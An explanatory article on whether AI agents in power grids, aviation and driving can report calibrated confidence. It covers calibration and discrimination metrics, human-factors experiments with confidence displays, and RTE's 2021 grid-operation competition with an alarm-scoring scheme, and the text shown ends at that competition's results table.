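# Can AI agents in energy and transport report how sure they are? The evidence on calibrated confidence

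## What calibrated confidence means and how it is measured

AI agents are systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, or recommend those actions to someone. They now advise grid operators, drive robotaxis and take part in air traffic control trials. In most of these settings a person, here called the operator, stays responsible for the outcome. The operator may be a dispatcher in a grid control room, a pilot, or a remote assistant who helps a taxi that has stopped. The agent is sometimes wrong, and operators do not have time to redo all of its work.

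A dispatcher might receive a recommendation to open one breaker and close another so that power flows around an overloaded line. She can simulate the plan first, which takes minutes she may not have, or switch immediately. If she had a good estimate of how likely each recommendation was to be wrong, she could simulate the doubtful ones and carry out the rest right away.

### What an agent can report about itself

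Such an estimate is a self-report, which here means anything an agent emits about its own reliability. It can be a number ("90 per cent"), a hedging phrase ("probably"), a warning, a request for help or a refusal to answer. A designer can build a warning, request or refusal from a number by setting a threshold. The agent acts when the number is above the threshold and otherwise passes the decision to a person, which is a handover. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents built on language models should also explain why they are unsure, which options remain and what information would settle the matter. Such an explanation would be useful to a dispatcher, but it is harder than a number to score against a track record.

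It also matters how a confidence estimate is produced. Stated confidence is a probability or phrase that a language model writes when asked how sure it is. Computed uncertainty is a measure that software calculates from the model's outputs, its internal activity or its past errors. One simple method asks the model the same question ten times and counts how many answers agree. Another, conformal prediction, uses past errors to draw a range around a forecast. According to *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, while agreement between repeated answers is a coarse measure because ten answers can only produce steps of 10 per cent.

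### Calibration, discrimination and the scores

Confidence is calibrated if it agrees with frequency. Write c for the confidence attached to a case, and let Y be 1 if the agent turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. Perfect calibration then means

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, for every value p that the agent uses.

If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that an accurate model is not necessarily well calibrated. A small, old image-recognition network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, the share of cases it got right. A much deeper and more accurate network was overconfident, meaning that its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

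The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, compares the share of right answers in each bin, acc(m), with the average confidence there, conf(m), and weights each gap by the number of cases n(m) in the bin:

ECE = Σ (n(m)/n) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

A perfect ECE is zero. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. Both measures depend on where the evaluator draws the bin edges, and that choice can change which of two methods looks better. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats ECE as only a secondary check because an uninformative predictor can score well on it.

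That happens because calibration is a property of averages. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time and attaches 70 per cent to everything is perfectly calibrated, and its number never helps anyone to find an error. The missing property is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates the cases that succeed from those that fail. Its standard measure goes by the unwieldy name of area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong prediction at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

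AUROC = Pr(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · Pr(c_right = c_wrong)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the agent's confidence perfectly separates correct answers from wrong ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so adding ten points to every value would leave it unchanged.

The Brier score takes in both properties. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

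Brier = (1/n) · Σ (cᵢ − Yᵢ)²

It is also a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability and by no other report. The proof is short. If the true probability of success is q and the agent reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest when p = q. Plain distance, |c − Y|, lacks this property. When q is 70 per cent, a report of 100 per cent minimises the expected distance, so training or rewarding an agent by that rule would encourage exaggeration. The logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −ln(p) for a success and −ln(1 − p) for a failure, is also strictly proper and penalises confident mistakes far more heavily.

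### Three agents with the same success rate

Suppose three agents each make 100 switching recommendations, and each gets 70 right. Agent A reports 90 per cent confidence in every recommendation, and agent B reports 70 per cent. Agent C reports 95 per cent confidence in 60 recommendations, of which 57 are right, and 32.5 per cent in the other 40, of which 13 are right.

| Agent | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
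|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| C | 70% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

B and C have the same ECE but different Brier scores. A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows where the difference comes from. The Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating hard cases from easy ones, plus a term that depends only on the base rate and here equals 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The penalty is 0.04 for A and zero for B and C. The reward is about 0.09 for C and zero for the other two.

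The difference affects the dispatcher's workload. Suppose a check takes one unit of effort and always finds the error if there is one, while a missed error adds eight units. She should then check whenever the chance of error exceeds one in eight, that is, whenever confidence is below 87.5 per cent. With agent A she never checks, and 30 errors add 240 units. With agent B she always checks, which takes 100 units. With agent C she checks 40 recommendations and misses three errors, for a total of 40 + 24 = 64 units. B's calibrated confidence reduces her effort by more than half compared with A, but only C's confidence helps her choose which recommendations to check.

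Language models tend to be worse than agent C at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. It also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that is wrong a quarter of the time. To cut its error rate to 5 per cent by withholding doubtful answers, the model must also withhold 52 per cent of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28 per cent, and it becomes negligible only from 0.95 upwards. The exact figures will not carry over to switching plans, but the trade-off applies to any agent that hands over its doubtful cases. Hedging on every answer does not avoid it, because a warning on every recommendation, like agent B's reported confidence, does not show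 which ones are more likely to be wrong.

### Why recalibration cannot turn B into C

Engineers can repair miscalibration after training without touching the model. The classic method is Platt scaling. It takes the raw score z behind a prediction, from which the model's own probability is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and replaces that probability with

q = σ(az + b)

where engineers fit the two constants a and b on held-out cases with known outcomes. Temperature scaling is the still simpler variant in which b is zero and one constant shrinks or stretches all the scores.

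Agent A gives every prediction the same raw score, about 2.2, so Platt scaling can only replace it with another single number. The best fit is 70 per cent, which makes A's predictions the same as B's. No choice of a and b can make them match C's. More generally, as long as a is positive, the curve always rises and the cases stay in the same order, so AUROC does not change.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex to judge whether finished software patches would work. Platt scaling cut the ECE of its estimates from 0.42 to 0.01, but that figure alone would be misleading. The AUROC was 0.58, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.46 to 0.70, so on 100 tasks the estimates were not reliably better than a coin flip at telling good patches from bad.

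### Several steps in a row

An agent cannot reliably calculate its confidence in a switching plan by multiplying its confidence in each step, because the steps may not be independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a two-step example. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent gives each 50 per cent confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 25 per cent for the plan. But if both steps depend on the same hidden fact, such as whether a sensor reading is correct, they succeed or fail together and the plan works half the time. If each step succeeds exactly when the other fails, the plan never works.

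So a vendor's evidence that an agent is calibrated at each step doesn't show how often its plans succeed. Lin and colleagues recommend testing the estimate for the whole run against the final outcome, separately at each checkpoint, because pooling the checkpoints lets early underconfidence cancel later overconfidence. Retries further complicate the link between step-level calibration and plan success, because a plan can still succeed after a failed step if the agent can retry it.

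### Noise, ignorance and unfamiliar conditions

An agent that forecasts the load on a power line may be uncertain because wind gusts are hard to predict. It may also be uncertain, or ought to be, because engineers have rewired a substation in a way that never occurred in its training data. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty, which comes from noise, aleatoric. They call the second kind, which comes from ignorance, epistemic, and only this kind would shrink with more data.

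A standard formula separates them. Imagine many models θ that all fit the training data, each with its own prediction for the outcome y given the input x, and let H be entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + I(y; θ | x)

The last term measures how far the models disagree. If ten models all predict 50 per cent, the doubt comes entirely from noise. If five predict 0 per cent and five predict 100 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent, but the doubt comes entirely from ignorance.

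Researchers disagree about how to define ignorance, as Kirchhof and colleagues show with nearly the same case. Ignorance is at its maximum here if it is measured by how much the candidate models disagree, but almost zero if it is measured by how many models remain plausible, because only two are left. They also cite experiments in which estimates of ignorance and noise were strongly correlated, with rank correlations from 0.8 to 0.999. Language models pose a more basic problem. An operator has a single trained model and no others to compare it with, so the formula counts all of its uncertainty as noise, even when the model lacks the relevant fact.

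The distinction is still useful because each kind of uncertainty calls for a different response. If an instruction is ambiguous, the agent should ask the operator what it means. If a fact is missing, the agent should search for it or hand the task over. Asking cannot resolve uncertainty about a gust of wind, so the agent should allow a wider safety margin. A dispatcher who sees only "60 per cent" cannot tell which kind of uncertainty she is facing.

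Ignorance does the most damage under distribution shift, when a system meets conditions that differ from those it was trained or tested on. Recalibration assumes no such shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image-recognition networks on satellite and aerial pictures, then added simulated cloud. On two of the clear datasets the ECE was about 0.02. Under cloud it rose to 0.25 for networks pretrained on ordinary photographs and to 0.44 for those pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery. Temperature scaling could not counteract this. A more elaborate method roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

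In the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15 per cent, yet a rule meant to withhold low-confidence answers let nearly all answers through. An agent using such a rule would rarely hand over in the conditions where it needed to. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recalibration helped under mild image corruption but could leave calibration worse than no correction when the corruption was severe. These results come from classifiers of still images. An agent that acts over time has more chances to notice a problem, but also more ways to go wrong before it notices.

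### Checking a claim of 99.9 per cent

In the example above, a missed error cost eight times as much as a check. A switching error that blacks out a district might cost a thousand times as much. By the same arithmetic, the dispatcher should skip the check only if confidence exceeds 1 − 1/1,000, or 99.9 per cent, which is far above even agent C's best cases.

Suppose an agent does attach 99.9 per cent to some of its recommendations. How many would someone have to observe to believe it? If the true success rate is R, the chance of n successes in a row is R to the power n. To show with statistical confidence C that the rate is at least R, a tester needs this many trials without a single failure:

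n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For R = 0.999 and C = 95 per cent, the test requires 2,995 recommendations without a failure. A shortcut from medicine gives nearly the same figure, 3,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains that when n cases produce no adverse events, the risk could still be as high as 3/n. At ten such recommendations a day, reaching 2,995 takes about ten months. One failure raises the requirement to roughly 4,700. Only recommendations labelled 99.9 per cent count, because results from easier or harder ones don't test that label.

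*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock, gives the formula. To show that such cars cause deaths at no higher a rate than human drivers in the United States, which is 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, it would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 400 years. A simulator can run trials much faster, but the result then depends on how closely it matches the real grid or road, and any mismatch is another case of distribution shift.

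The standard scores do not help much here either. If an agent reports 99.9 per cent confidence in cases where it succeeds 99 per cent of the time, its ECE is 0.009. Most papers would report that as excellent calibration, even though the agent fails ten times as often as its confidence implies.

### The operator's side

So far the dispatcher has acted on the number exactly as she should, but real operators may not. Trust calibration is the match between how much an operator relies on a system and how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* calls trust that exceeds a system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. It also describes resolution, a human counterpart to discrimination. Trust has poor resolution if it barely changes when the system's capability changes a lot. A dispatcher who treats 95 per cent and 32.5 per cent much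 the same gets little more from agent C than from agent B.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, pushes people towards overtrust. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and which drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. A self-report has to counter both habits. Testing whether it does requires experiments with pilots and vehicle supervisors, because a score computed from the agent's record alone cannot show how people respond to the report.

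## Pilots and vehicle supervisors who were shown a system's confidence

Ice on an aircraft's wing can disturb the airflow near the ailerons and roll the aircraft, while ice on the tailplane can push the nose down. The recoveries are nearly opposite, so a pilot who mistakes one problem for the other can make things worse. On the approach to a runway, the pilot has little height or time to discover the mistake.

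In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the icing status, and nine had a display of recommended actions. Both displays improved the pilots' handling when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with a display did worse than those with no aid, particularly if the display recommended actions.

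McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether confidence information would help pilots decide when to follow a decision aid. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved as the aircraft would. A neural network helped them detect and handle icing. One group knew only the network's overall reliability. The other group had a continually updated graph of the network's current and recent confidence.

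Pilots with the graph had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the network's accuracy more closely. The reversals may be the most useful of these results, because a falling confidence line could give a pilot who has started the wrong recovery a reason to abandon it while there is still time.

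### An experiment in which confidence made no difference

Eighteen years later, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) found no overall benefit from confidence information. In the experiment, 131 undergraduates chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily someone could spot the vehicle, each with a stated weight, and on conditions such as rain along the route. Software called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A. The student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other, Plan B, and then learned which was correct.

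The Recommender was right on 75 per cent of missions. For 67 of the students, each recommendation came with a label, "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which they learned in training meant 90 and 60 per cent. The other 64 saw no label. In every block of 100 missions, 45 of the 50 recommendations with the higher label were right, as were 30 of the 50 with the lower label. So the labels were perfectly calibrated, and their AUROC works out at 0.70, at the low end of what Yona, Geva and Matias found for language models on factual questions.

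The experiment also varied transparency, or how much of the Recommender's reasoning was on the screen. Every student did one block of missions at each level. At the low level, a table showed how heavily the Recommender weighted travel time, fuel and visibility. The high level also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each of the three, and bar graphs of its calculations, including which conditions it had included and how much each counted. If it had left out the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so a student could find the mistake, whereas a confidence label shows only that a mistake is more or less likely. But an error did not always mean the recommendation was wrong, because the Recommender also made harmless errors in a tenth of its correct recommendations.

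| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency, no confidence | 85% | 72% | 1.79 |
| Low transparency, confidence | 87% | 72% | 1.83 |
| High transparency, no confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.18 |
| High transparency, confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.13 |

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the impressions that right and wrong advice make on them, and a value of zero means they cannot tell the two apart. Transparency had a large effect on sensitivity (partial eta squared of 0.16, where 0.14 conventionally counts as large) and a larger one on the acceptance of right advice (0.34). Transparency also helped people make correct decisions faster and lowered their perceived workload. Confidence labels had no significant effect on any of these measures,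 or on trust or perceived usability.

Transparency helped students accept more of the right advice, but it did not help them catch more of the wrong advice. For a safety engineer, the failure to catch wrong advice is more worrying.

The labels did affect the students' decisions. Those who saw them rejected about 75 per cent of the wrong advice labelled somewhat confident, but only about 65 per cent of the wrong advice labelled highly confident. They also accepted more of the right advice under the higher label, and decided half a second to a second faster. The labels made them more or less likely to agree but did not improve their ability to tell good advice from bad, and over a whole block the increases and decreases in agreement roughly cancelled out.

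### Why the two experiments disagree

The accuracy of low-confidence advice differed greatly between the two experiments. As Tatasciore and colleagues point out, the icing aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 per cent when it was low. With two possible responses, a pilot should therefore do the opposite of low-confidence advice. Pilots commonly reported doing so, although this made them wrong whenever that advice was right. The Recommender's low-confidence advice was right 60 per cent of the time, so a student who always went against it would have cut the share of correct choices from 75 to 65 per cent.

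A calculation from signal detection theory, the source of d′, shows how much there was to gain. Let p be the chance that the advice is right. If an operator's own check has sensitivity d′, and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best possible accuracy is

accuracy = p · Φ(d′/2 + b) + (1 − p) · Φ(d′/2 − b), with b = ln(p/(1 − p)) / d′

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and b is how far the operator should lean towards accepting. The value of p is the overall reliability unless the operator has confidence information, in which case it changes from case to case. The table assumes that high and low confidence are equally common. That was true for the Recommender but is a simplification for the icing aid, which also had an intermediate level.

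| Best possible accuracy | Knowing overall reliability | Knowing confidence as well |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender, operator cannot check | 75% | 75% |
| Recommender, operator checks with d′ = 2 | 87% | 89% |
| Icing aid, operator cannot check | 57% | 82% |
| Icing aid, operator checks with d′ = 2 | 84% | 90% |

The students' sensitivity was close to 2, so perfect use of the labels would have gained them about 1.5 percentage points, an effect that an experiment of this size would usually miss. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether people can use confidence information, because these labels could hardly have helped them. By the same calculation, the students leaned about the right amount towards the somewhat confident advice but only half as far as they should have towards the highly confident advice. That restraint would make sense if accepting wrong advice were much worse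 than rejecting right advice.

The gain might be even smaller in practice. The experimenters assigned the confidence labels at random among the right recommendations and among the wrong ones, so low confidence was unrelated to how hard a mission was. A deployed agent is likely to be least confident in cases that its operator also finds hard, where the operator is least able to check its recommendation.

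The operator's ability to check the system's advice matters just as much. The students had everything they needed on the screen, whereas a pilot in cloud has no comparable way to work out where the ice is. In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, the students chose the better vehicle 82 to 84 per cent of the time, which was already more accurate than the software. With its help and more practice, they reached about 84 per cent without labels and 85 per cent with them.

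Checking was much harder in Spain and Bliss's 2009 experiment, *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, in which 41 students saw a simulated radar image for one second. After the image disappeared, a detection aid gave 25, 50 or 75 per cent confidence that it had contained an enemy target, and these figures matched how often a target was there. With so little else to go on, students followed the figures closely, reporting a target in 34, 52 and 77 per cent of cases respectively when the images were clear.

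Spain and Bliss also found what they regard as a drawback. At 75 per cent confidence, students raised a false alarm on 63 per cent of the clear images without a target, compared with 36 per cent when they had no aid. Leaning towards "yes" was sensible at that confidence level because three quarters of the images contained a target, although the higher rate looks like automation bias. In a set of 24 images, only six had no target at that level, compared with 12 when there was no aid, so students raised about four false alarms per set either way.

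Time pressure and competing tasks could also explain part of the disagreement. The pilots also had to fly the aircraft, while the students had only one task and usually finished it in under half the time allowed. Tatasciore and colleagues note that graded alarms, which distinguish "potentially too high" from "too high", worked better than on-off alarms in experiments where people had a second task. A hint about which alarms to check is more useful to someone who is too busy to check them all.

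In a drone experiment reported in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people searched for targets in virtual reality. A coloured marker showed an AI assistant's verdict on each object, and they had two and a half seconds to respond. When the assistant was wrong, their accuracy was 50.2 per cent if its verdict came instantly and 61.1 per cent if it came after a delay. When it was right, they scored 87.1 and 90.3 per cent. A delay may give people time to form their own view first, but the slower assistant was also more accurate, which could have affected how people treated its verdicts. The experiment supports the idea that haste makes people follow wrong advice, but it doesn't show that a confidence score would have stopped them, because none was displayed.

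The pilots also saw a trend, while the students saw a label. The format of a single value doesn't seem to matter much. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether a cloud of dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. An aid gave its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage, and none of these formats improved how people used the aid. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* cites a similar finding by Rechkemmer and Yin that a confidence percentage had limited effect on reliance when people also knew the model's accuracy on test data.

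A trend display might still help in a situation that develops over minutes, because the operator can reverse an earlier decision. The students made only one choice per mission, so they had no earlier decision to reverse. No experiment described here varied the trend display on its own, so its contribution to the pilots' results is unknown. The gap between 25 and 60 per cent is the best-supported explanation, since it predicts a large benefit in one experiment and almost none in the other.

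### Weather risk that people cannot work out themselves

If showing a system's confidence helps operators most when they can't check its output, it should help with storm forecasts. Parmar and Thomas (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, tested such a forecast on 324 students who were not pilots. The students looked at weather radar images of severe storms and judged whether a flight path was safe, or which of two was safer. Most also saw, beside each path, the percentage chance that the aircraft would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes.

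A single figure for the whole path spares people a calculation that they do badly. If the risk in each of T periods is p, and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one encounter is

1 − (1 − p)^T

A 5 per cent risk in each of nine five-minute periods comes to 37 per cent over the flight, which few people would guess. Even this calculation is only a rough guide, because real storm cells move together and so the periods aren't independent. The same problem makes an agent's confidence in a multi-step plan hard to calculate from its confidence in each step.

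The experimenters generated the percentages from the known outcomes, at three levels of accuracy. The lowest level roughly matched current forecasting, and the highest would require considerable technical advances. The students rated their confidence in each decision after making it. Parmar and Thomas evaluated both the tool and the students with the Brier score, where lower is better.

| Tool | Tool's Brier score | Students' Brier score |
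|---|---|---|
| None, radar images only | – | 0.24 |
| Near current accuracy | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Moderate accuracy | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| High accuracy | 0.04 | 0.14 |

With radar images alone, students scored about the same as someone who answers "50 per cent" every time, a score of 0.25. The tool improved both their decisions and their confidence ratings, and a better tool helped more. But at every level of tool quality, the students did worse than the tool. On the trials with a single path, a student could have matched the tool's score by adopting its number.

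Students with a tool of current accuracy achieved about a third of the possible improvement over the score without a tool, and those with the best tool achieved half. Students improved with practice, and those with the best tool scored 0.12 in the later test phase, after 20 training trials with feedback. Even with accurate numbers and some training, they left a good part of the information unused. They may have mixed the tool's estimate with their own reading of the radar, which was nearly worthless on its own.

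Pilots might do better because they have seen more storms, or they might put more weight on their own judgement, and an experiment with students can't show which.

### Warnings only when someone relies on the system too much

People can also overlook a confidence display. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, built an online drone simulator in which people inspected a road for potholes. At each checkpoint they could let the drone's software judge the image or judge it themselves. The software was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and its accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than chance. An on-screen indicator showed the software's reliability throughout.

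People who judged images themselves were right at least 80 per cent of the time in either weather, so they should have switched to manual inspection after the storm began. But those who had only the indicator inspected manually 15 per cent of the time in good weather and 22 per cent in the storm, which was not a significant change.

Four other groups also received a cue when they relied on the software too much. The simulator gave the cue if a person chose automatic inspection when manual inspection was more accurate, and had done the same at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes, or the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea." All four groups switched to manual inspection significantly more often in the storm. The written sentence worked best, raising the manual share from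 17 to 63 per cent.

The effect on the results was less certain. Accuracy in the storm was 72 per cent with the written cue and 60 per cent without any cue, but the differences among the five groups were not statistically significant. Sensitivity improved significantly with the written cue, from 0.38 to 0.92. Okamura and Yamada analysed only 116 of the 194 participants, because the other 78 steered the drone off the route and ran out of time. People who struggle with the controls might respond to warnings differently.

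The indicator's failure does not fit well with the icing results. Unlike the instructor pilots, the online participants were new to their system, and they had only a few minutes to learn what the indicator meant for their choices. They did not have to work this out with the written cue, which was closer to advice than to a confidence score because it referred directly to the choice they had just made.

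Such a cue also requires knowledge that the experimenters had but a real system may lack. They set the software's accuracy and knew in advance when people would do better than the software. An agent in a control room would need sound estimates of its own reliability and the operator's under current conditions. If it missed the change in the weather, it would give no cue. Frequent cues would also use up the operator's attention.

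It is better to judge such cues by what people do, as this experiment did, than by how much they say they trust the system. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, most of which measured stated trust or willingness to use a system. In the study that deliberately introduced AI errors, people's reliance on the advice fell less than their trust ratings did. None of the six used a formal calibration analysis to compare people's expectations with the system's record.

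### Overconfident systems and vague words

In the vehicle, radar and weather experiments, the experimenters knew the outcomes in advance and matched the confidence figures to them. An agent in service can't know the outcomes in advance and may be overconfident, in which case people who readily follow its confidence score will accept more wrong advice. Suppose the Recommender had labelled all its advice "highly confident" while still being right only 75 per cent of the time. If students had treated that label as they did in the experiment, they would have accepted about nine of the 25 wrong recommendations in each block, compared with about seven under the accurate labels. The students had feedback after every mission and might have learned to discount the label, but a grid dispatcher often won't find out whether the rejected alternative would have worked.

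Professionals also respond to displayed reliability. In *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*, Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues (2022) asked ten specialists in digital construction tools to try two versions of a planning aid for a building renovation. The specialists adjusted how much they relied on the aid, and how confident they were themselves, according to the reliability it displayed. The indicators also made them more willing to commit to preliminary decisions. A study of ten people is only suggestive, but it gives no reason to expect that expertise alone would protect an operator from an inflated score.

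What people are told about a system also affects how they respond to its confidence. Spain and Bliss described their detection aid to some students as highly advanced and to others as obsolete, although its confidence was equally accurate in both cases. When the radar images were poor and the aid reported 75 per cent confidence, students reported a target in about 20 of 24 images with the "advanced" aid and 18 with the "obsolete" one. A vendor's reputation could similarly affect how an operator interprets an agent's confidence, whatever the agent's track record.

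Verbal labels add another difficulty because people may interpret them differently. Tatasciore and colleagues chose them so that students would not have to interpret numbers, but then had to teach the students that "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent. Without that training, a student could reasonably have read it as 80 per cent, or as a warning not to rely on the advice. Operators who read "probably" in a language model's answer usually have no such definition. Percentages are sometimes easier to use than other formats. Parmar and Thomas cite research on wind forecasts in which people understood "90 per cent chance" better than "9 out of 10" and made better decisions with it.

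## A power-grid agent that had to warn before it failed

Experimenters set the confidence figures in most of the studies of pilots and vehicle supervisors, but an agent in service has to produce its own warnings. In 2021 RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage grid, held a competition to test whether agents could do this. Entrants built agents to run a simulated grid, and the agents earned points for keeping the power on and for sending an alarm in good time when they were about to fail.

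*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest's design and results. RTE had held similar contests since 2019. The agents had steadily improved at running the grid but still caused blackouts. Marot (2022), in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, concluded that nobody would let such an agent run a grid alone and that operators would not trust it. RTE therefore wanted an assistant that could tell a dispatcher when to take over.

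### The grid and the opponent

The simulated grid had 36 substations, about a third of a standard test network. Each of the 24 test scenarios covered one week in 2,016 five-minute steps. At every step the agent saw the flow on each line and the power each node produced and consumed. It could switch lines off and on, rearrange the connections inside a substation, or change how much the power stations generated. Changing generation costs money. Switching lines and rearranging connections can reroute power at almost no cost, but the agent had more than 70,000 such actions to choose from.

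A line that stays overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnects automatically. Its power then shifts to the remaining lines, which may overload in turn. If any consumers lose their supply, the simulator records a blackout and ends the week.

The organisers also added an opponent, a program that disconnected one of ten lines about once a day, at random times, for two to eight hours. It disconnected heavily loaded lines more often. The agent could simulate the immediate effect of an action before taking it, as a dispatcher would, but it could not find out when the opponent would disconnect the next line.

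### How an alarm earns points

The alarm is a very simple self-report. The agent either sends one or does not, and if it does, it names which of three areas of the grid is in danger. Operators in control rooms already have more alarms and screens than they can follow, according to Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*. The competition therefore made alarms scarce by giving the agent an attention budget, a rough model of how much interruption an operator can take. With α(t) as the budget at step t:

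α(t+1) = α(t) − 1, if the agent sends an alarm

α(t+1) = min(3, α(t) + 1.5/288), if it does not

There are 288 steps in a day, so the budget recovers by 1.5 a day. The agent cannot send an alarm when the budget is below 1. A full budget allows three alarms in a row, and after that roughly one every 16 hours.

An alarm is valid if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. With less time than that, an operator could not study the problem, and an earlier alarm would be too unspecific to help. The organisers chose 35 minutes as the ideal. A week without a blackout earns 100 points, however many alarms the agent sent. A blackout without a valid alarm earns −200. If there was a valid alarm, the printed formula for its score is

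S = 100 · (1 − |L − 35| / 25) · F

where L is the warning time in minutes, and F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. If there were several valid alarms, only the best one counts. The average over the 24 weeks makes up 30 per cent of an agent's total score, and the quality and cost of its grid operation make up the other 70 per cent.

In one November week, for example, the winning agent sent an alarm 40 minutes before the blackout. That is 5 minutes from the ideal, so the formula gives 100 · (1 − 5/25) = 80 points for the right area and about 53 for the wrong one. The published score is 64. The formula and the results do not agree, and the mismatch disappears if the timing penalty is squared:

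S = 100 · (1 − ((L − 35)/25)²) · F

This gives 96 points for the right area and, with F at two thirds, 64 for the wrong one. The squared version reproduces the published scores of all nine valid alarms by the two best agents. The linear version matches only the two alarms that came exactly 35 minutes ahead, for which both versions give the same score. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, which defines a reward that entrants could use to train their agents, also squares the distance. The linear formula still appears in the journal version that Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) published under the same title. Squaring the distance reduces the penalty for poor timing, so an alarm 15 minutes ahead in the right area earns 36 points instead of 20.

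Warning of a failure affected the score much more than naming the right area. Replacing a missed failure with a perfect alarm gained 300 points in that week, which added 3.75 points to the total score, while naming the right area instead of the wrong one added at most 0.4 points to the total. An entrant with limited time therefore had good reason to work on sending some valid alarm and to neglect the location.

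### What the two best agents achieved

The winner entered as Xd_silly and the runner-up as SupremaciaChina. Each kept the grid running through 16 of the 24 weeks and failed in the other eight, and they had seven of those failed weeks in common. The table gives the score of each agent's best alarm in every week that at least one of them failed. A score of −200 means no alarm was valid.

| Week | Xd_silly: minutes of warning | Score | SupremaciaChina: minutes of warning | Score |
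|---|---|---|---|---|
| December, first | 10 | −200 | 10 | −200 |
| December, second | 45 | 56 | 40 | 64 |
| February | 10 | −200 | 15 | 24 |
| January, first | 20 | 42.7 | 75 | −200 |
| January, second | 35 | 66.7 | 45 | 56 |
| June | 35 | 100 | no blackout | 100 |
| March | no blackout | 100 | 10 | −200 |
| November, first | 40 | 64 | 10 | −200 |
| November, second | 10 | −200 | 20 | 42.7 |

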